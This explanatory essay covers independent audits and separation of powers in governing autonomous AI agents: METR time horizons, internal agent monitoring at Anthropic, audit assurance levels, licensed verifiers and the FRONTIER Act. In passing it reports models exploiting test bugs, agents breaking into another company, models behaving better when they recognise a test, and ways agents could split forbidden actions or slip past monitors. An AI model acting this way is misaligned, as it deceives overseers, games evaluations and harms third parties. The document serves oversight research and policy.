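# Independent auditors and separation of powers in the governance of autonomous AI systems

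## What needs overseeing, and the two institutions taken as models

Independent audit and the separation of powers are two old ways of keeping a powerful organisation answerable to people who cannot watch it directly. Companies publish accounts, and outside accountants check them. States divide power among a legislature, an executive and courts so that officials in one branch can stop officials in another. Researchers, AI companies and legislators now propose to apply both arrangements to AI systems that act for long stretches without supervision. Some proposals would have independent bodies audit frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Others would divide oversight among AI systems, by having some audit the rest or by giving them separate powers over a common task.

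### AI agents and their supervisors

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no human direction between steps. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next. An agent asked to speed up a slow website might read the code, run some tests, guess at the fault, rewrite a file, test again and put the new version online. The person who set the task may see only a short message at the end. Checking the work properly means reading the record of every step, since any step could hide a mistake, a shortcut or something nobody authorised. This is tedious but feasible for one agent's afternoon of work. As agents become more autonomous and more numerous, the records get longer and multiply, but a reviewer has no more time to read them.

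The most widely cited measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for that model as "at least" 16 hours.

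METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press account of the update, which says that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure is third-hand and may be unreliable.

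A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The result may not extend to every two-day job, because METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and picks tasks with clear success criteria that a program can score. Its human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than a colleague who already knows the code. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent fails half the time. Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test.

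Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons badly overstate performance on real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier and agents can manage only much shorter ones. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He may well be right, and that matters a good deal for forecasts. It matters less for oversight, which has more work to check if agents succeed at long tasks and must check it more closely if they often fail.

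The best public figures are Anthropic's own, from September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Software screens every action before the agent carries it out. Over the month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person, roughly one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software chooses which ones. Whether 50 is too few depends on how often the filters miss something serious, which is hard to learn from the cases they catch.

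Anthropic also said that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. On a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, a model leads when it "can complete most of [a] task end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The next level up is full autonomy, which Anthropic says Claude has not reached in any area it measured. The 26% deserves some caution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes Anthropic's admission that no standard method exists for such counts, and that using AI systems to grade AI-generated work carries a risk.

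Supervisors are already under strain. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, summarised in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Agents' working hours overtook those of the staff in March, and by August the agents that employees direct themselves were working six times as many hours as the employees. These hours count computing and tool use, so they measure the volume of the agents' work rather than its value. According to a Russian report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reading everything produced in the sessions that employees direct could take more than half the working week in some teams.

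Agents in the study spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give an instruction, a decision or an approval. This is reassuring because it means people are still involved, but it also creates a temptation to require fewer approvals, since that is the easiest way to get more work out of a waiting agent. The harm a missed step can cause is no longer hypothetical since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

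### Why a test before release comes too late

Anthropic's 30,000 agents are an example of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before the public can use them. A model may write training code, run experiments and use company systems well before outsiders test the finished version ahead of its public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, observed that developers already used models internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and might one day have reason never to release the most advanced ones. Pre-release testing comes too late to catch harm a model has already done inside the company, and it does not cover models that are never released.

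The primer compared this with aviation, chemistry and nuclear power, where strict rules govern the handling of dangerous products whether or not they reach the market. For AI, it found no governance of internal deployment. That claim, made in April 2025, is now too strong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) counts California's SB 53, which targets loss of human control over frontier systems, among the rules meant to cover such risks. It still finds gaps, because the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so blurred that a system in daily internal use can escape obligations entirely. The paper's more interesting point is that internal use affects what is later released. If a company's best models help to build its next ones, choices that no outsider sees determine what the public will get and when.

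A recent example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR identified there, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own output, but even if the true figure is much lower, tests of public products would have missed the models with the most influence on Anthropic's research.

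### What makes something an audit

People use "audit" loosely for almost any inspection. In the strict sense an audit has six parts, all of which appear in the audit of a company's annual accounts. The company claims a profit of £40 million. Investors and lenders rely on that claim but cannot check the books themselves. An accounting firm independent of the company examines the claim. The firm applies a standard, the accounting rules that define profit. It gathers evidence by writing to the company's banks, sampling invoices and counting warehouse stock. Then it publishes a conclusion on whether the accounts give a fair picture.

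A financial audit needs a definite claim to test, a standard to test it against, and an independent examiner, and it is pointless if any of these is missing. If there is no standard, two honest examiners can look at the same books and disagree without either being wrong. If the examiner isn't independent, investors still have only the company's word, as shareholders in the energy company Enron discovered in 2001.

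The parts carry over to AI fairly directly. A developer might claim that its newest model stays below the danger thresholds in its safety framework, the published document where it sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Customers, governments and the public rely on that claim. An outside organisation acting as auditor could examine test results, training records and logs, and interview staff. The standard is the weak part, because AI safety has no rules as settled as those for calculating profit.

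An evaluation is narrower, because an evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves and need not judge any claim by the company. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) describes one example. METR's staff had ten business days of access to the model through a programming interface and used five tasks to test its capabilities, in order to learn whether it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. METR states that it did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Nor did it assess the model's alignment, that is, whether its aims and conduct match what its developers intend. A judgment about compliance needs measurements like these, but they are not enough to establish it.

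A continuous monitor watches actions as they happen or soon afterwards and may be able to block them, whereas audits and evaluations take place at intervals. Anthropic's screening software is a monitor that works to Anthropic's own rules, which leaves plenty for an outside auditor to do. The auditor could test the company's claim that every action on the platform passes through the screen, look for routes around it, and plant bad actions to see how many get through.

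Writers use "AI auditor" both for people who audit AI and for AI that audits. An external auditor is always an organisation of people, while an auditing AI is an AI system used to examine another AI system's behaviour, training or records. A firm of people reads slowly and may depend on fees from the company it examines. An auditing AI can read a million transcripts, but it may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote them.

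### Separation of powers, and checks and balances

Separation of powers divides the functions of government among different bodies so that none can act alone. In a state, the legislature makes the law, the executive carries it out and the courts decide disputes about it. A small charity does something similar with its money. One trustee approves an invoice, the treasurer pays it, and a third person compares the bank statement with the receipts. This arrangement doesn't rely on everyone being honest, because a treasurer who wants to steal has to find an accomplice or hope that the others are careless. With AI agents, one agent might propose a change to a company's software, a second approve it and a third carry it out.

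Checks and balances are the means by which one body can stop another. An American president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a large enough majority. A pharmacist who sees a dangerous dose on a prescription can refuse to dispense it until the doctor confirms. Without this check, doctor and pharmacist would still have separate jobs, but the second job would add little safety. Having the power to refuse is also not enough, since a pharmacist who never reads the prescriptions won't catch the dangerous dose. James Madison, a framer of the US constitution, held that each branch needs both the means and a motive to resist the others. It is unclear what would give an AI agent the motive.

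The two institutions also act at different points. An auditor examines and reports but usually can't stop anything, so the report has an effect only if investors, customers or a regulator act on it. A body with a veto can stop an action, but it is part of the system it checks, and outsiders may never learn how it used its power.

### Five proposals and four disputes

Five proposals build on these models. Professional audit would have external auditors examine frontier developers much as accountants examine banks. Under licensed verification, governments would license private bodies to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, though some critics would rather send government inspectors. A third proposal would use AI auditors to keep up with the volume of work agents produce. A fourth would either give each AI system only part of a task or have rival systems expose one another's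 faults. The most ambitious would create a legislature, an executive and a court among the agents.

Their supporters disagree over four questions. Can auditors stay independent of the companies they audit? How much can outsiders see, and how much of it may they publish? Will AI systems that are meant to check one another miss the same faults, or even work together to defeat those checks? Who holds the overseers to account, whether they are firms or machines?

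## The case for professional audits of AI companies

Outside testers have so far mostly examined AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that external auditors should examine the companies too, because a company can run a well-tested model badly. The paper is the fullest version of the proposal, though not all of its 48 authors endorse every claim. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Some of AVERI's backers would benefit if audits became common. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, they include the AI Underwriting Company, which would then find AI risks easier to insure. AVERI itself has less to gain because, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, it plans some pilot audits but does not aim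 to become the industry's auditor.

### Earlier audits of algorithms

Audits of algorithms are older than frontier AI. Academics and campaigners carried out many of the early ones, usually from outside the company and on one system at a time. Miranda Bogen, then an analyst at the research group Upturn, co-wrote a study showing that Facebook's advert delivery system could produce biased outcomes (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Outsiders can find such patterns by studying results, but they can't easily find out what the company knew or who decided that the system was ready.

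Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, proposed regular audits for automated systems such as driverless cars, medical devices and trading software. Before a system went into use, its developers would rank each possible harm by likelihood and severity and explain how they had reduced the risks. Once it was running, a recorder like an aircraft's black box would keep an audit trail so that investigators could reconstruct accidents and near misses. The system would also have to follow local and industry rules, so a care robot might have to meet both its city's privacy rules and health regulations. Auditors would turn these requirements into pass-or-fail tests. Insurers, courts and government agencies would press companies to comply. An insurer, for instance, might refuse to cover a fleet of cars that had not been audited.

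The black box suits AI agents well because they already record each step. Pass-or-fail rules are harder to apply, since nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. Falco and colleagues also expressed more confidence in financial audit than is found in the 2026 paper. They wrote that people trust audited accounts except in cases of malfeasance and fraud, such as Enron, whereas the 2026 paper presents Enron as a central warning.

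Little of this had reached frontier developers by October 2024, when researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held a workshop on outside evaluation. Freedom to Tinker reports that the keynote speaker, Rumman Chowdhury, complained that companies still wrote their own tests and graded themselves.

### Why examine the whole company

An AI developer can't publish everything about its safeguards, because some details would help people steal its models or bypass the safeguards. Most readers couldn't interpret those details anyway. Outsiders also have reason to doubt the developer's own assessment, because the managers who judge whether a model is safe enough also want to release it before their competitors release theirs.

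The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show how badly self-assessment can go. Brundage and colleagues recount that the American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

An independent auditor can read confidential material and publish only a conclusion. Audits also help careful developers, because buyers currently can't tell them apart from careless competitors that make the same safety claims without paying for the safeguards.

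Auditing only the model would miss much of the risk. The 2026 paper uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one part as if it described the whole company, and gives four ways to make this mistake. An auditor might study the flagship product and never see an internal research model with much wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the finding no longer describes the system in use. Parts that are safe separately might be unsafe in combination, as when a model refuses a harmful request in a chat but carries it out piece by piece once other software chains the steps together. The company might also protect its public product well but poorly secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

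Internal deployment makes these gaps more serious. Dean Ball, a co-author of the paper, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that society relies mainly on "faith in the frontier labs" for automated AI research to go well. Ball doubted that policymakers could design good safety standards and did not want the government to impose any at that point, but someone can distrust regulators and still want the labs to be checked.

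Auditors would test a company's models and the software around them, examine its computing hardware, and study how it makes decisions, such as who can stop a release and whether staff feel able to object. They would examine the hardware partly because unaccounted-for computing may point to an undisclosed training run. The audits would cover risks such as misuse, theft, agents that do things nobody intended, and users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

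For each risk, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If they checked only the claims, a company could pass by promising very little. The industry still has few established practices, and judging a company's culture is harder than scoring a test. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture, so this part of the proposal is untried.

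### Access and the four assurance levels

An auditor with black-box access can send requests to a model and read its replies, as a customer can. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. Auditors of a company would also want incident reports, decision logs, records of computing use, and interviews with staff. Most evaluators had only black-box access when the paper appeared in January 2026.

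Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, and the paper's solutions come largely from other industries. Auditors could work on the company's premises or devices under strict confidentiality agreements, and only a few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material. The company should not be able to watch the auditors' tests or train its models on them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts on trust.

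AAL-1 is an audit of one system over a few weeks or months. The auditors have black-box access to several versions, can switch some filters off, and see a limited set of internal documents. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. For everything else, they rely heavily on what the company tells them.

At AAL-2 the auditors spend months gathering their own evidence. They get gray-box access, samples of logs and records of past incidents. They repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one the company runs. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

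AAL-3 drops much of that assumption. The audit lasts for years, covers the whole company and includes white-box access. Auditors follow major decisions as managers make them, and software monitors changes in the models and in computing use. Someone other than the company has to pay. The audit should uncover most concealment, provided that nobody has tampered with the monitoring tools and at least one auditor is honest and competent.

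AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company cheats at every opportunity. Several teams, working independently, inspect buildings without warning, test hardware for tampering and rely on logs that reveal any alteration. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" and suggests that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

The authors recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year, which is not much for a company that spends billions on computing. Neither is feasible yet, which is a greater obstacle than the cost. In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

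The auditor's report would state the scope, including any access the company refused, then the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasons for them and any recommendations. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version. The public would get a summary, which the auditor would confirm is fair. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor would keep a record of its objections. A conclusion would lapse when the facts it was based on changed, because an audit of one model version under one set of safety settings provides little evidence about the company after it replaces the model or the settings.

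### An imagined audit of one claim

Suppose a developer runs thousands of agents internally, screens their actions with software, and claims that its monitoring would catch an agent that acts outside its task. An auditor can't test this claim until the company defines its terms. The company has to say whether the monitoring covers every internal agent or only those on the main platform, and whether an agent counts as caught if someone notices a week later. It also has to say what falls outside the task. Copying passwords the agent doesn't need clearly does, but rewriting a failing test instead of fixing the program is harder to classify. The company might settle on a stricter claim that the monitor covers all internal agents, flags at least 99% of seriously unauthorised actions, and puts each flagged action before a person within an hour.

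The auditor asks for the monitor's rules, their change history, and a list of every platform where agents run. It also asks for records of computing use, past incidents, the alert queue, and logs of agents' sessions, including those in which the monitor flagged nothing. It interviews the people who handle alerts and the engineers who can switch the monitor off.

The auditor first checks coverage by comparing the computing records with the monitor's logs. Agents that used computing power but do not appear in the logs were running unmonitored, so the claim is false for them, however good the monitor is.

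Next, the auditor has agents attempt 300 unauthorised actions in an isolated copy of the company's systems, without warning the reviewers. If the monitor flags all 300, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in a hundred actions of that kind. If the monitor misses nine, its true miss rate is probably between about 1.6% and 5.6%, and the claim of 99% fails.

A test covers only the kinds of behavior the auditor thought to try. A real agent might split a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps, or do something that never occurred to the auditor. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says that test results rarely show much beyond the settings in which testers obtained them. The best available remedy comes from computer security, where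 companies hire skilled attackers to look for weaknesses that aren't on any checklist. Using such attackers in AI audits widens the range of tests, but the auditor still can't claim to have tried everything.

The auditor should also read sessions that the monitor passed, since any violations it missed would be there. Such violations may be very rare. If one passed session in 100,000 contains a serious violation, an auditor who reads 1,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, and would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance.

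Last, the auditor traces alerts to the people who received them, because a correct alert that sits unread over a weekend doesn't meet the company's one-hour promise.

The auditor may find that the evidence supports the claim, or that it does so with an exception, such as one research group's agents running unmonitored for a month. The auditor may also reject the claim, or decline to reach a conclusion because the company withheld the logs. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company can't justify withholding evidence. Even if every test goes well, what the auditor can conclude depends on the assurance level.

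| Level | What the auditor could say | What the auditor would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "In three weeks of testing, the monitor that the company gave us flagged every violation we planted." | The company uses the same monitor on its own agents. |
| AAL-2 | "This monitor runs on the platforms we sampled, and staff there handled alerts within an hour." | The other platforms are similar, and nobody has hidden one. |
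| AAL-3 | "Over the past year, no substantial group of agents ran outside the monitor." | Nobody has tampered with the tools that told us so. |
| AAL-4 | "We would have found unmonitored agents even if the company had tried to hide them." | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat. |

At AAL-1 the auditor can't endorse the company's claim about its agents, because the evidence only covers a piece of software. Readers could easily miss this. Financial auditors have long struggled with a similar "expectations gap", in which the public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud when auditors promise less than that.

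### What audits can do about deliberate deception

The 2026 paper draws lessons from several industries. Food inspectors test at several stages, so that one test can catch what another missed. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power study near misses as early warnings. Finance shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive records at scale, but Brundage and colleagues admit that audits have a "weak track record at detecting deliberate fraud", which is a difficulty for their proposal.

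An auditor mostly sees what the company lets it see. A dishonest developer could run its monitor on the platforms being audited and turn it off on the rest. In a conversation with Lawfare, Brundage discussed a related difficulty, the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose engines polluted less when their software recognised an emissions test. An AI model that can recognise a test might behave better during it, even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

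According to the authors, auditors can state plainly that their work doesn't cover certain kinds of deception. An audit that does cover them needs unusually deep access, demanding tests and strong deterrents against misrepresentation. The authors' suggestions include rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and "compute accounting", which means tracking a company's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed project.

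Stating an audit's limits plainly is honest, but the conclusion still holds only if the company is truthful, and doubts about that were a large part of the reason for wanting an audit. Deep access would provide more assurance, but it is part of AAL-3 and AAL-4, which nobody can yet carry out.

Compute accounting should work well against secret training runs, because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of hardware. It would do little about someone who switches off a safeguard or walks out with a model's weights on a USB stick. The paper gives both as examples of small acts with large consequences. Rewards for whistleblowers could help expose such acts if somebody knows about them, but fewer employees may know as AI agents take over more of the work.

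Deterrents have a poor record, at least for auditors. Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. Enron's auditor lost its customers, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. Penalties for executives who lie to auditors might work better, but they too only deter people who expect to get caught, so detection remains a problem.

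The remedies therefore won't solve the problem of fraud until the higher levels exist, but AAL-2 audits still have value in the meantime. A company can believe that its monitor covers every platform and be wrong because an engineer exempted one and forgot about it. An AAL-2 audit has a good chance of finding the exemption. It also makes lying harder, because the company has to give specific answers to someone who will check them, and more people have to keep the secret when the company gives a false answer than when it says nothing.

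Bogen, who now leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Brundage and colleagues largely accept this. They look to insurers, large customers and government buyers to demand good audits, and they think legal requirements may be necessary for companies that none of these can influence. The European Union's code of practice already asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, as Fortune (2026) notes, and California has asked experts whether to define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

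### Why auditing would need automation

Financial auditing has been training professionals since the 19th century. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation outside the companies developing the models. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, has 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Universities could supply more people, but probably not quickly enough.

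In the imagined audit, reading 300,000 agent sessions at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working full-time for a year. That would complete one test of one claim at one company, and the company might change its monitor the following week.

Under the proposal, audits would therefore rely heavily on automation. Software could read logs continuously, compare the system in use with the one the auditors examined, and suspend a certificate when the two differ. AI could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to hand over. People would be able to inspect these tools, and auditors would still make the professional judgments.

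Automating the audit makes its conclusion less certain, because the conclusion then depends on how well the software recognises violations. Suppose an auditing AI goes through all 300,000 sessions but recognises only half of the violations in them. The chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to about 78%. To measure the AI's detection rate, the auditor would have to plant violations in the logs and count how many the AI finds, as the auditor did with the company's monitor.

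## The case for licensed private verifiers, and for government inspectors instead

Licensed verification relies on law from the start, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat legal requirements as a fallback. A government decides which private bodies are fit to judge a developer's safeguards, then either rewards developers for hiring one or requires them to.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first set out the idea of licensed private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), starts from two weaknesses in how governments now make rules for AI. Officials can't turn a broad aim, such as preventing models from helping terrorists, into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry bodies have the technical knowledge, but many of the choices are about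 values, such as what counts as discrimination by a facial recognition system, and the engineers who would make those choices are unelected.

Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which must each show that their methods would achieve that outcome. One regulator might search driving data for risky behaviour, while another might demand changes to the software. Every car company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and can fine it. The government tracks accidents among the cars each regulator oversees and can revoke the regulator's licence if those cars crash too often.

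Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They shouldn't be able to compete by tolerating more crashes, because the licence sets a minimum safety standard. Hadfield and Clark want a market because they doubt that governments would invent the necessary tools themselves, and they hope that profit would draw engineers and investors from building AI to checking it. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a company could enter all of them under one regulator while each country kept its own targets.

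One proposed scheme for frontier models aims to reduce the risk of biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack a model to see whether they can get it to do harm. A panel of experts would license only companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make such weapons. The panel would also define "high confidence" and could revise the definition as methods improved.

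Regulators of self-driving cars are much easier to judge by results, because accidents are common enough to count. An AI catastrophe might not happen for years even under a bad regulator. Suppose a careful regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and a lax one lets it rise to 5%. The lax regulator would still have a 77% chance of going five years without a catastrophe. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by their methods, which requires much of the technical knowledge it hoped they would supply.

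The market may also be too small. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers couldn't sustain a competitive market, because each private regulator needs several clients and a real risk of losing some. They also acknowledge that regulators might try to win business by helping clients cheat, and that the scheme can't make a government willing to regulate.

### Fathom's version and its protection from lawsuits

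Hadfield and Clark would compel companies to hire a regulator. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verification to American legislators, changed their model to make participation voluntary. In its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies that pass earn a public mark of trust and some legal certainty. Scholl points out that Fathom also leaves out the private regulator's power to impose penalties. If a client refuses to comply, the verifier can therefore do little except refuse certification, and may lose the client's fees by doing so.

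The legal certainty is partial protection from lawsuits. Fathom first proposed that a state's attorney general license the private bodies, and that certification give a developer an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage. Someone could still sue, but the developer could defend itself by proving that it held a certificate. California's SB 813 took this approach in 2025, with an exception for intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Fathom's later version offers a rebuttable presumption, so a court would side with the company on the presumed point unless the person suing disproved it.

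Ball (2025) proposed a narrower liability shield in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was a fellow at Fathom. It covers only harm from customers' misuse. If a fraudster used a certified company's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims would have a harder time suing the developer. The shield wouldn't help a developer whose own agents broke into another company.

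This is a reasonable trade if the checks are good, since lawsuits are a slow way to settle whether software was safe and begin only after someone has been hurt. If the checks are poor, victims give up part of their claim for nothing. A voluntary scheme also has to offer a reward big enough to attract developers who would rather stay out, who are probably the ones that most need checking.

### The FRONTIER Act

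In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a compulsory version in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). A Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), called it the strongest federal regulation of AI yet. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it.

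| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and hire an outside auditor every year |
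| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That seems a mistake, because if better methods let a smaller company train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

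### Keeping to a plan, and having a good one

The annual auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework. The licensed verifier judges whether the framework itself is good enough, and does the same for the developer's governance, monitoring and response to the risks it finds.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will spend two weeks before each release trying to get bioweapon instructions out of the model, and that it will delay the release if they succeed. The auditor can check test logs and release dates to see whether the company did this. If staff spent the two weeks and found nothing, the company complied. The verifier has to ask whether two weeks was long enough, whether any of the testers knew much biology, and what the company does about models it uses internally and never releases. The company could therefore pass the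 audit but fail the verifier's assessment on the same evidence.

The audit is still worth having, since a good plan protects nobody if staff ignore it. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for what companies promise in their frameworks. But the verifier would make most of the difficult judgments.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the bill lists, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

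Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits but might help someone start a pandemic costing $1 trillion. On the simplest reading of the bill, the safeguards are adequate if the chance of that pandemic is below 2%, so a verifier who put it at 1% would pass the company and one who put it at 3% would fail it. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. Doing so is harder than building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes as already difficult.

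The standard is also surprisingly permissive. Many people would reject a 1% chance of a pandemic whatever the benefits, especially when most of the benefits would go to the company and its customers while anyone could catch the disease.

### Verifiers' licences and legal immunity

Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, strayed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had found the problem and recommended a proper fix that the developer failed to carry out.

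The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are strictest for the annual auditor. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. For licensed verifiers, the bill leaves the details to the Under Secretary, whose rules must cover the verifiers' funding, revenue, staff and leaders. Each developer would hire its own verifier. The bill doesn't assign verifiers or limit how often a developer may change them, so a verifier that writes a critical report could still lose its client.

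Fathom's earlier proposals protected developers from lawsuits, but this bill protects the verifiers. If a licensed verifier had assessed the model involved in a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. If an AI cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property and hurt nobody, the owners couldn't sue the verifier even if it had lied.

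Some protection from liability makes sense, because a single lawsuit could ruin a small firm that assessed a frontier model. But Hadfield and Clark list immunity from liability among the reasons that credit rating agencies failed before the 2008 financial crisis. If verifiers were largely shielded from lawsuits, the threat of losing their licences would have to hold them accountable.

### From a bad report to an emergency order

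A verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response is enough. A developer that refused access or misled the government in its response could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no explicit fine for admitting a fault and not fixing it, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could perhaps close this gap.

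A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The first order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations up to ten years in prison. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

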